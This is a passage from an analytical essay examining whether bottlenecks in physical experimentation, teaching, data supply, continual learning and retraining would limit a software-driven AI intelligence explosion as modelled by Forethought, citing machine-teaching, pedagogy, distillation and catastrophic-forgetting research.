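A seed takes days to germinate no matter how fast the observer thinks. If a human researcher spends one day planning each experiment and 30 days waiting for the result, an AI that thinks 30 times as fast shortens the cycle from 31 days to just over 30.

Running experiments side by side helps more, but the learner loses some of the benefit of choosing them because it has to pick several before seeing any results. In the dial example, if every trial takes a month, the learner can still find the threshold to within 0.001 in much less than ten months by running more trials in parallel.

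| Trials at a time | Rounds | Total trials | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 months |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 3 months |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 2 months |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 1 month |

Spending more money cannot reduce the time below one month. Simulation can, but only if the simulator is already accurate about what the experiment would test, and people often run experiments because nobody knows that yet.

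AI research mostly avoids this limit because its experiments are programs. An AI with access to a data centre can intervene on a training run as directly as a child can drop a spoon, without needing a body. Forethought's software explosion scenario also holds hardware constant, so the research doesn't have to wait for better chips.

Those experiments do use the company's compute, so it is valuable to choose them well. If each trial takes 1e25 FLOP, ten trials use 1% as much compute as a 1e28 FLOP training run, and 1,000 trials use as much as the run itself. Adding the trials to the run therefore raises total compute by 0.004 OOMs in the first case and 0.3 OOMs in the second. Real training runs have many settings that affect one another and results that vary by chance, so clever choices probably save less than in the dial example. But human researchers face the same difficulty, and having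 a body doesn't help them with it. For AI research, the offset from lacking a body is therefore probably close to zero.

An AI can learn physical skills from many bodies at once. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered about 200 million miles, as much as 400 people who each drive 10,000 miles a year for fifty years. Even so, a 1e28 FLOP training run needs about 6e14 data points by the Chinchilla formula. If each robot supplied one data point per second, the rate Davidson and Houlden assume for a brain, 10,000 robots working for a year would supply 3e11, about a two-thousandth of that. Collecting all of it in a year would take some 19 million robots. Video and simulation could fill much of the gap, and a second of experience may be worth more than one data point. But for skills that people have barely recorded and nobody can simulate well, such as handling an unfamiliar material, the largest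 of Forethought's listed gains depends on how many robots exist and how long they have been working, though better software can get more out of each hour they record.

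## Learning from teachers and culture

People can learn how an unfamiliar material behaves by running an experiment or by asking someone who has already run it, and they mostly ask. Teachers choose what to show a particular learner, and the learner infers more from it by knowing that the teacher chose it. Each generation also passes on what it knows to the next. An AI gets much of the same knowledge from human writing and other models, but these sources don't contain what no person or model yet knows.

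### How few examples a teacher needs

In the dial problem, locating the threshold to within 0.001 took about 1,000 random trials or ten well-chosen ones. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the same problem to show what a teacher adds. A teacher who knows that the machine fails above 0.3 can show that it works at 0.2995 and fails at 0.3005, so the threshold must lie between the two. Two examples are enough for any precision, because the teacher can move them closer together. A learner who chooses the trials alone needs 30 to locate the threshold to within a billionth.

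Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, generalise this into a measure called the teaching dimension. For each concept in a class, they take the shortest list of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other. The teaching dimension is the length of the longest of these lists:

TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (length of the shortest list that only c fits).

For a dial with a fixed number of settings, it is 2. The list has to work for any learner that accepts only concepts consistent with the examples, so a teacher and learner can't rely on a secret code.

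Some classes are much harder to teach. Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches and at most one is faulty. A teacher can show that switch 7 is faulty by demonstrating that switch alone. But to show that every switch works, the teacher has to demonstrate all 1,000, since any switch left out might be the faulty one. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, and a teacher is no quicker than a learner testing the switches alone.

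A good teacher also takes account of how the learner learns. Suppose a teacher wants to convey a straight line through the origin with a slope of 2, and shows the point (1, 2). A learner that fits the line to the point gets the slope right. A learner that uses ridge regression, a method that pulls estimates towards zero, might get a slope of 1. Zhu and colleagues show that the teacher can correct for this by moving the point off the true line. Showing (1, 4) instead leads the second learner to a slope of exactly 2. A teacher who doesn't know the learner's method can ask the learner to predict a new case and infer the method from the answer, much as a tutor asks a pupil questions.

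AI developers know their learner's method exactly, unlike human tutors, so they could tailor material more closely than any school can. This is a reason to take the upper part of Forethought's range for better data seriously. But Goldman and Kearns proved that finding the shortest list of teaching examples is equivalent to minimum set covering, a search problem known to be hard. Preparing ideal material can therefore take a lot of computation even when the teacher knows the answer.

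### Learning more because someone chose the examples

A learner who knows that the teacher is helpful can conclude from a single working switch that all 1,000 work, because a helpful teacher would have demonstrated a faulty one if there were any. Seeing one switch work is by itself almost no evidence about the other 999, so nearly all the information comes from the teacher's choice of which switch to show.

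Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two linked rules:

P_teacher(d|h) ∝ P_learner(h|d)^α

P_learner(h|d) ∝ P_teacher(d|h) × P(h)

Here h is a possible answer, d is the set of examples, and P(h) is how likely the learner thought h was before seeing the examples. The teacher favours examples that make the learner believe the right answer (the first rule), and the learner favours answers for which a teacher would have picked those examples (the second). The parameter α measures how consistently the teacher picks the most helpful examples. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among true examples. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1.

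For example, suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to only squeak or to both squeak and light up. An adult demonstrates one function, the squeak. If the adult picked the function at random, a toy with both would have squeaked half the time, so the child should be 67% sure that the toy only squeaks.

Now suppose the adult wants to teach. If the toy has two functions, a squeak would leave the child only 33% sure that it has both, whereas the light would make the child certain. An adult who chooses in proportion to these probabilities would show the squeak a quarter of the time. A child who realises this and hears a squeak becomes 80% sure that the toy only squeaks, and the adult can then take that into account.

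| Rounds of reasoning about each other | Chance that the adult shows the squeak if the toy has both functions | Child's confidence, after a squeak, that the toy only squeaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 1/2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 80% |
| 2 | 1/6 | 86% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 89% |
| Without end | 0 | 100% |

People need not go through these rounds in their heads. The model describes the result of such reasoning, and a habit or an instinct could produce the same result.

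Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 undergraduates with a game about a hidden rectangle. Eighteen first acted as teachers, marking points inside or outside a rectangle to help someone else find it. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points they marked inside it were in the corners, and 97% of those outside were near its edge. These 18 and another 26 students then saw marked points and were told that a teacher had chosen them. When they saw two points, both inside the rectangle, they tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners. The remaining 29, who had picked the points themselves, did not.

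A learner who knows that two points are opposite corners of a rectangle can work out the rectangle from them. A learner who does not know this needs six points: the two corners and one just outside each side. Trusting the teacher therefore cuts the lesson from six points to two. The experiment shows that people make this kind of inference, but it did not measure how much faster they learned.

Even infants seem to treat some of what adults do as a lesson. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container and then, as the babies watched, hid it under another. Ten-month-olds often still searched under the first. They made this mistake less often when the adult hid the toy without calling their names or looking back and forth between them and the container, apparently because they did not take the hiding as a lesson. This readiness to be taught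 may be inherited.

Software can make the same inference. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people teach text-matching patterns by example, and found that helpful examples come in clusters that differ from a random sample. It then added reasoning about the teacher to an existing learning algorithm as a proof of concept. But Zhu and colleagues noted in 2018 that most machine learners still treat their data as a random sample. This inference doesn't seem to need extra computation on the scale of a training run, so a lasting offset is unlikely.

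### What instruction costs the learner

A child who concludes that a toy only squeaks will stop looking for other functions. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this on 85 preschoolers in a science museum. Their toy had four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside a tube.

One group watched an adult explain how the toy worked and make it squeak. A second group saw the same lesson, but the adult stopped immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her seem to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth group saw no demonstration. All the children then played for as long as they liked.

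| What the child saw | Play time (seconds) | Different actions tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The taught children also tried fewer things in the first minute, so stopping sooner does not fully explain the difference. In a second experiment, children explored less after overhearing a lesson to another child, but not after watching one given to an adult. This fits the model, because a teacher would choose the same examples for two children who know equally little.

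Bonawitz and colleagues argue that instruction makes learning more efficient while reducing discovery. They measured the reduction in discovery, but they derived the gain in efficiency from a mathematical analysis and did not time how quickly children learned to work the squeaker.

A single child has to accept this trade-off, but an AI company could teach some copies of a system, let others explore, and combine what they learn.

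### Knowledge that builds up over generations

Teaching also affects how much a society can know. Suppose each generation fails to pass on 10% of its knowledge and discovers 5 new units. The stock of knowledge grows until the losses equal the discoveries, at 50 units. If the loss falls to 1%, the stock can reach 500 without anyone becoming more inventive. The psychologist Michael Tomasello uses the term "cultural ratchet" for the mechanism that prevents knowledge from being lost. Another psychologist, Gergely Csibra, has argued that teaching explains this ratchet, and that only humans have a natural ability to teach and be taught.

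In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. One of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage within 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children instructed and copied one another and shared rewards, and those who received more of this help tended to get further. The study supports the link between teaching and accumulation, though it tested accumulation over only three stages.

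People also learn from others who are not trying to teach them. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 people for a treasure hunt in which they could explore or accept a small penalty to watch a better-informed player. Participants watched when the other player's goal made that player's next moves useful to them, and finished in 38 steps on average. A program that always kept watching until the other player reached something took 46 steps. A program that inferred the other player's goal and weighed the penalty for watching took 37, so in this small game software could match people at deciding when to learn from others.

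AI can retain and build on what it has learned better than any human society can, because a company can copy a trained network without losing anything. Forethought's list already includes part of this advantage in its entry on better coordination.

### The work of earlier generations

The human baseline of 1e24 FLOP includes one person's learning but not the work of discovering what that person learns. For example, if 100,000 machine-learning researchers had each worked eight hours a day for ten years, their brains would have performed about 1e28 FLOP, as much as ASARA's training run. A student who studied their results eight hours a day for five years would use about 5e22 FLOP, about 200,000 times less.

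This does not justify subtracting 5.3 OOMs from the ceiling. An AI can read the same papers as the student, and the 1e28 FLOP for ASARA's training also leaves out the researchers' work. Up to the human level, the omission therefore does not bias the comparison in either direction.

Forethought's estimate of a 3 to 300 times gain from better data is harder to defend. It treats the material people learn from as poor, but teachers, authors and editors have already selected much of it. Although most of a person's life is spent on unselected experience, Forethought already counts most of those hours as waste in its estimate of the gain from more relevant data. The gain from better data can therefore come only from improving focused study, where teachers already choose most of the material.

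Suppose ideal material would be 300 times as good as unselected experience, and an expert's lessons and textbooks are already ten times as good. Ideal material would then add only a factor of 30, or 1.5 OOMs instead of 2.5. Davidson and Houlden avoid part of this problem by comparing an outstanding teacher with an ordinary textbook. But their baseline is a person who becomes an expert, and many experts had outstanding teachers. Any correction for this would reduce the listed gain itself, so subtracting a separate offset for teaching would count the effect of teaching twice.

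### Language models as pupils

AI receives human culture mainly through text, in far larger amounts than any person could read. It also depends on human teachers. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that engineers collect, format and select the data for each stage of training, while a child switches between watching, trying things out and following instructions without such help. They describe learning in current AI as "outsourced" to human experts. This weakness is part of the gap between current AI and the human level, because ASARA would by definition do those experts' work.

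BabyLM, a contest for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, has tested several ways of teaching. The first round, in 2023, drew more than 30 submissions. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, thanks to an improved network design. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which arranges the text from simple to difficult. Most failed, but a few achieved modest improvements. Ordering text is only a small part of teaching, though, because a fixed order cannot respond to what the learner has misunderstood.

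The third round, in 2025, therefore added a track in which a larger model could give the student feedback during training. Salhan, Gu and colleagues studied conversations between such a pair in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025). Students trained on 100 million words were poor at conversation. When asked what it liked to do in summer, one replied that the months were hotter and colder. Further training on purpose-built dialogues made replies more grammatical and coherent. Adapting how the teacher produced its side of the conversation added little.

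For its fourth round, in 2026, the BabyLM Challenge dropped its separate interaction track and allowed teacher feedback in the main tracks instead. The main tracks limit models to 10 million or 100 million words and, according to *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), to ten passes over them. The teacher models have been trained on far more text, so a good result with a teacher would not show that a model can learn language from so little text alone. Similarly, a child's word count leaves out the language the parents heard when they learned to speak.

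The most successful form of teaching between models is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The teacher can supply a probability for every word that might come next, whereas ordinary text shows only the word that did, so the student gets more information from each position in the text.

The technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025) compared distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one, with practice without a teacher. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Practice through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. In distillation, the model wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the larger model gave at each word. This raised the score to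 74.4% and took 1,800 hours.

Getting a better result with a tenth of the computation saves at least 1 OOM, not counting the one-off computation used to train the teacher, which a company can spread over many students. Other kinds of teaching between models help less. For example, having another model paraphrase the training text mostly helped small models in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Rewording a text helps little if it adds nothing that the student could not have learned from the original.

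### When no better teacher exists

Distillation can bring a student up to its teacher's level with few resources, but a software explosion has to go beyond the best existing teacher. In the dial problem, two examples are enough only because the teacher already knows the threshold. If nobody knows it, finding it takes ten trials, five times as many. In harder problems, the gap between discovering an answer and being told it can be far larger, as the comparison between the student and the 100,000 researchers suggests.

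At this point it does matter that the baseline leaves out earlier generations. A person becomes an expert with 1e24 FLOP partly because other experts help. Forethought's gains multiply that efficiency to far above the human level, where no such help exists. If good teaching makes study ten times as efficient as working things out alone, an AI without it has an offset of 1 OOM for everything beyond human knowledge. Forethought's model already counts part of this extra work in its separate estimate of how much research effort each software improvement takes, so the offset should include only the extra computation needed to train a system in the new skills.

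Soon after the paper appeared, a LessWrong reader raised the problem of data supply. The reader noted that much recent progress had come from using up existing books and web pages, and that more AI researchers could not find another internet's worth of data. Davidson agreed that the neglect of data was "one of the biggest weaknesses of this model", and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion. He expected AI systems to make their own data by building virtual environments and recording demonstrations. He wrote that they would probably have no source as easy as the internet, but that the internet is poorly suited to teaching real work, and lessons designed for the skills that most need improvement might do much better. The reader replied that this significantly limited how much the model had changed their mind.

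In Forethought's 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best material that developers can easily get from human experts and their work. He expects AI to teach itself beyond that point. It can think longer than usual about a problem and then train on the better answer. It can also set itself problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

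For instance, if a model solves a kind of problem once in 100 attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 100 attempts produce one good demonstration on average. A model trained on many such demonstrations solves these problems more often and can move on to harder ones. The method needs no superior teacher, but each demonstration takes 100 times the computation of a single attempt. It also needs a reliable check, which is easier for code than for a judgement about which research project to pursue.

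The offset depends on the share of each training run's computation that goes into making the material. It is 0.18 OOMs if the share is a third and 2 OOMs if it is 99%. Nobody has measured this share for a system above the human level. Davidson suggests, as an illustration, that each step of progress might take 50% longer, as it would on fixed hardware if a third of the computation went into making the material.

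Davidson argues that such a handicap would slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose three successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 9 and 4.5 months and still get shorter. But this depends on the handicap staying the same. If it doubled each time, so that the steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as before, each would last 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson expects each step to be harder by roughly the same factor. He also notes that data in many fields has been approaching the human ceiling for some time, so if software progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

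New inventions create another teaching problem. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote after the original paper, rather than from the paper itself. When an AI system invents a successor, no such collection will exist. A human researcher could learn a good deal from one clear description, but a model with today's data efficiency would need many varied examples, and AI-written text often teaches models less well than human writing. Davidson calls this problem a "paradigm tax". Companies would have to generate the examples or pass over promising ideas, and either would slow progress. He expects the tax to disappear once AI can learn from as few examples as people do, probably late in the explosion. In that case, it would delay progress without lowering the ceiling on software efficiency.

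## Learning throughout life without retraining

A researcher who reads about a new method can use it the next day and still remember last year's work. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Users can put new information into its context, the text it processes at one time, but the model loses that information when the conversation ends. To make the information permanent, a developer has to change the parameters, which can damage what the model learned earlier.

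### Why new learning can erase old skills

A neural network stores many skills in the same parameters. Training on new data adjusts those parameters to reduce the error on that data, even if the changes damage old skills. Researchers call this loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how learning a new answer can make an old one wrong. The model multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. It starts with a = 1 and b = 1, so it correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. It is then trained to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only a affects this answer, so training raises a to 3. The model now gets the new case right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

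The model had enough capacity to fit both cases. With a = 3 and b = −1, it outputs 3 in the new case and 2 in the old one, and training on the two cases together would find those values. Larger networks also forget because they run out of capacity. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), forgetting is a natural result of compression, since a network of limited size must lose some information to store new information.

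The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model has to replay more and more as its experience grows. If a model learns ten equal batches and replays all the earlier ones with each new batch, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches, 5.5 times as many as without replay. For 100 batches the factor is about 50, or 1.7 OOMs. Replaying only a sample takes far less computation. If old examples always make up half of the training data, the computation only doubles.

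### Why a network can lose the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training a network on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet photograph after training on 1,200 examples. They tested the network only on the current task, so forgetting earlier ones did not lower its score. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model.

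A new network starts with small random parameters, which give its units a variety of responses for training to build on. Long training reduces this variety. Some units stop responding to any input, and they rarely recover because the training method adjusts them only when they respond. Some parameters also grow so large that each update makes little difference.

Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. It tracks how much each unit contributes and regularly gives a few of the least useful units new random parameters. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks without the decline, with little extra computation.

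In another of their experiments, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end it was about 5 percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. These networks were tiny compared with a modern language model, so the numbers may not carry over, but the experiment shows that restarting can have benefits that continuing to train does not.

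### How brains combine fast and slow learning

The leading explanation of how brains avoid catastrophic forgetting is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus stores individual episodes quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap little, so one memory hardly disturbs another. The neocortex changes slowly and learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus then reactivates recent episodes, and the neocortex learns from them gradually, interleaved with older material. This resembles training a neural network on a mixture of old and new examples.

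The theory fits the effects of severe damage to the hippocampus. People with this damage usually can't form lasting memories of new events but keep much of what they learned long before the injury.

Dupoux and colleagues also review direct evidence of replay in rodents. Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. When a rat pauses, the place cells for its recent route fire again, in the original order or in reverse, and typically much faster than during the run. In deep sleep, the brain replays longer stretches of experience, sometimes in combinations that never occurred. Researchers have linked replay at rest to planning and replay in sleep to forming long-term memories.

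The human baseline of 1e24 FLOP already includes this replay because it counts sleep. An AI that spent a third of its computation on replay would therefore be no worse off than a person. But one of the gains Forethought lists assumes that an AI could study for 24 hours a day instead of eight. If the AI spent eight of those hours on replay, its advantage would fall from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2, or by 0.18 OOMs.

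### A proposal for machines that manage their own learning

Dupoux and colleagues argue that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. If the surroundings change, engineers have to build a new version with new data. A larger training set does not solve this, because the world keeps changing and always contains rare cases missing from the data.

One proposed design has three parts. System A learns from observation by predicting what it will perceive. System B learns from action by trying to reach goals. System M controls the other two, using signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty. It can direct attention to a particular input, switch from observing to experimenting, or cut off sensory input so that A and B can learn from stored episodes.

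For example, a household robot might encounter a kind of door handle that System A predicts badly. System M would detect the errors, have System B try the handle in different ways, and store the results for System A to learn from overnight.

Systems A and B would change throughout the machine's life, while System M would follow fixed rules, much like an instinct. The authors suggest finding those rules, and good starting parameters for A and B, through a search modelled on evolution. The search would need millions of data points, each of which would be one candidate's whole simulated life.

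This search could take an enormous amount of computation. A million lives at the human baseline of 1e24 FLOP each would take 1e30 FLOP, a hundred times ASARA's training run. At 1e21 FLOP per second, the rate in Davidson and Houlden's toy calculation, the search would last about 30 years. Each simulated life would have to use much less computation than a human one, which Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge requires large improvements in efficiency. If the search succeeded, later systems could copy the result, so the search would delay progress without creating a lasting offset.

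Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that fully autonomous learning was probably decades away. They saw existing ways of adapting a model during use as minor variations on a rigid system. Their criticism is accurate for the parameters of most deployed models, but a deployed system can also learn through its context and any notes it keeps.

### Keeping new knowledge in context and notes

The most direct way to give a model experience is to keep the whole history of its work in its context. When the history gets too long, software can summarise it, have the model keep notes, or store separate memories and retrieve the ones that seem relevant. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so they can't cause catastrophic forgetting in the network.

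*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such systems improve with practice. In one of its six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names and prices recorded in inconsistent units. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores better if it makes fewer. A system that learns how the database works should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

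To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has achieved 25% of the possible improvement.

| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
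| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| History, summarised when too long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Ten most relevant memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| A "playbook" revised after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
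| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using special memory systems. The results for GPT-5.4 are less clear, because Mem0 matched the full history on gain but had a lower overall score. Many systems also kept repeating early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

Those models date from February and March 2026, and learning from notes has improved since then. Epoch AI has models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game with 21 objectives, while taking notes. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported no improvement over up to 30 rounds. The models kept making the same tactical errors and tried few different decks. Even a guide with advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

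By October the best models were learning from practice. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with ten rounds of play instead of two, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. GPT-6 Astra's average score was higher than that of the median person Epoch AI recruited to play under similar conditions. But the improvement seems to level off, since extending the practice to 18 rounds made little difference.

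GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed that how a system stores its experience can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize reports that the run in which the model kept its hidden reasoning also cost less, at $19,000, than the run in which it could carry forward only its notes, at $26,000. Better memory saved computation here, presumably because the model had less to work out again.

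Reading notes takes some computation every time, but much less than retraining. A model with a trillion parameters uses roughly 2e12 FLOP per token it reads, so reading 100,000 tokens of notes takes about 2e17 FLOP, ignoring the extra computation for long contexts. The model could read them 50 billion times before using as much computation as a 1e28 FLOP training run. The main limitation is what a model can do with notes. A person who has practised a skill for years doesn't have to look up how to do it, and some skills are hard to write down.

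### Writing new knowledge into the parameters

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model, which makes interference likely. Lin and colleagues tried to limit the damage by changing very few. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a small number. When a new fact arrives, the method counts which slots the model uses to process it and scores each slot by

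(slot's share of all uses) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1)).

Here B is 1,000 batches of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use probably stores something general, such as grammar. The logarithm for that slot is log(1) = 0, so the method doesn't change it. The logarithm is about 6.9 for a slot that none of the batches use. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

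The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and checked how well it still answered unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters. With sparse updates, the score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

The model trained on 64 paraphrases of each fact, totaling at most 4,096 tokens per fact. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, teaching a million facts to a trillion-parameter model this way would take about 2.5e22 FLOP, or 1/400,000 of a 1e28 FLOP run. Space may be a tighter constraint than computation. If no two facts shared a slot, 1,000 facts would fill half of the million slots.

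The original method needed a model built with such a memory from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing models. It also reports fast learning with minimal forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same material produced little learning and badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that a model can easily recite a newly stored fact but has more trouble using it. The study taught Qwen3 models twenty facts in sequence. Sometimes a model stopped using an earlier fact even though its probabilities still showed a trace of it, so some apparent forgetting may be a failure to retrieve what the network still holds.

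*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. One method, GEPA, leaves the parameters unchanged and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, keeping the versions that score best. It improved the finance results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation trains the model on new examples while pulling its predictions towards those of its previous version. It was the only method that ended at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

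The same pull towards the past made it harder to replace outdated facts. In a test based on changes to Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO adapted best, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward. A learner that has to preserve skills and also revise beliefs may therefore need more than one way of updating.

The comparison also included test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its parameters while it reads an input. The version tested discards these changes before the next input, so it can't accumulate knowledge between tasks, and its results stayed largely flat. *Nested Learning* suggests combining short- and long-term learning in one network. Its Hope design contains memories that update at different rates, somewhat as the hippocampus and neocortex do. Hope improved continual learning and reasoning over long texts,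 and remained competitive as a general language model.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, rather than the processor time required. Each safety review and integration test applies to one set of parameters, so daily updates keep invalidating them. Forethought's scenario leaves out this problem by assuming that the company never pauses to check whether its systems are safe.

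As of late 2026, models can learn in context from experience, and new methods can add facts to their parameters with little forgetting. But nobody has shown a large model building up skills in its parameters over months of varied work, as a person does in a new job.

### What repeated retraining costs

A company without a good way to update its models can still retrain them from scratch. Ten runs of 1e28 FLOP take 1e29 FLOP in total, 1 OOM more than one run. This does not lower the ceiling on AI ability by 1 OOM, because the tenth run still has 1e28 FLOP and the best software available by then. The tenth model is as capable as it would be if the company had never trained the other nine. The company does lose time, since at 1e21 FLOP per second each run takes about four months and ten in a row take more than three years.

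How much useful learning each restart throws away also matters. For a learner that keeps the full benefit of all ten runs, the value of the first nine depends on how fast software improves in the meantime.

| Improvement in software between runs | Ten runs together, compared with the last alone | Advantage of never restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.11 times | 0.05 OOMs |
| Twofold | 2 times | 0.3 OOMs |
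| None | 10 times | 1 OOM |

During a fast explosion, the earlier training runs add almost nothing because they used much worse software. The advantage is largest when software has stopped improving, but then the company has no reason to restart training and can train its latest model for longer.

### Forethought's retraining variant

Retraining could still slow an intelligence explosion. If research speeds up but each training run takes as long as before, an AI company spends a growing share of its time waiting for runs to finish. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) suggests that the company could use some of its software gains to shorten the runs. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model with half the computation, in half the time, instead of training a better model in the same time as before.

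Suppose software has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. To halve the training time as well, the company needs a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger in extreme scenarios, such as when one doubling of software would have been enough and the company now needs two.

Forethought added this rule to its main simulation and found little change.

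| Amount of AI progress | Chance without retraining | Chance with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% |

Retraining makes rapid progress slightly more likely, which seems odd. One reason may be that the rule also lets the company lengthen its runs again when progress slows, which produces better models and softens the slowdown. The differences are also small enough to be partly chance. The paper's main simulation also leaves out retraining, yet it gives 18% where this table has 17%.

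Forethought's earlier note includes a simpler model in which retraining matters much more. It starts with a system trained on 1e29 FLOP. Without retraining, all the computation goes to finding better algorithms, which take effect immediately. With retraining, half goes to further training. The model has no limit on how far software can improve, so its explosion ends when ability becomes infinite.

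| Software doublings before research becomes twice as fast | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, if the first run took 30 days | Months with retraining, if it took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In this model, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. The difference from the main simulation is mostly due to the starting point. The simpler model assumes that AI research becomes fully automated while training runs still take one or three months, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that companies have already been shortening their runs as progress sped up. The small changes in the main simulation therefore depend on full automation arriving gradually. If it arrived suddenly, an explosion of less than ten months would be unlikely, according to Forethought's note, unless large gains came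 from improvements that need no retraining.

Even the slower results are optimistic in one respect, because the simpler model adds new training to what the system has already learned instead of starting from scratch. Both analyses also assume that a company can shorten a training run by dividing the work among more processors, which becomes harder if the best training methods use small batches.

Shorter training runs don't lower the limit on how far software efficiency can improve. A company that has halved its training time three times gives each new model an eighth of the original computation, or 0.9 orders of magnitude less. Its models are less capable than they could be while progress is fast, but it can return to full-length runs once progress slows.

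### Could a learner that never restarts go further?

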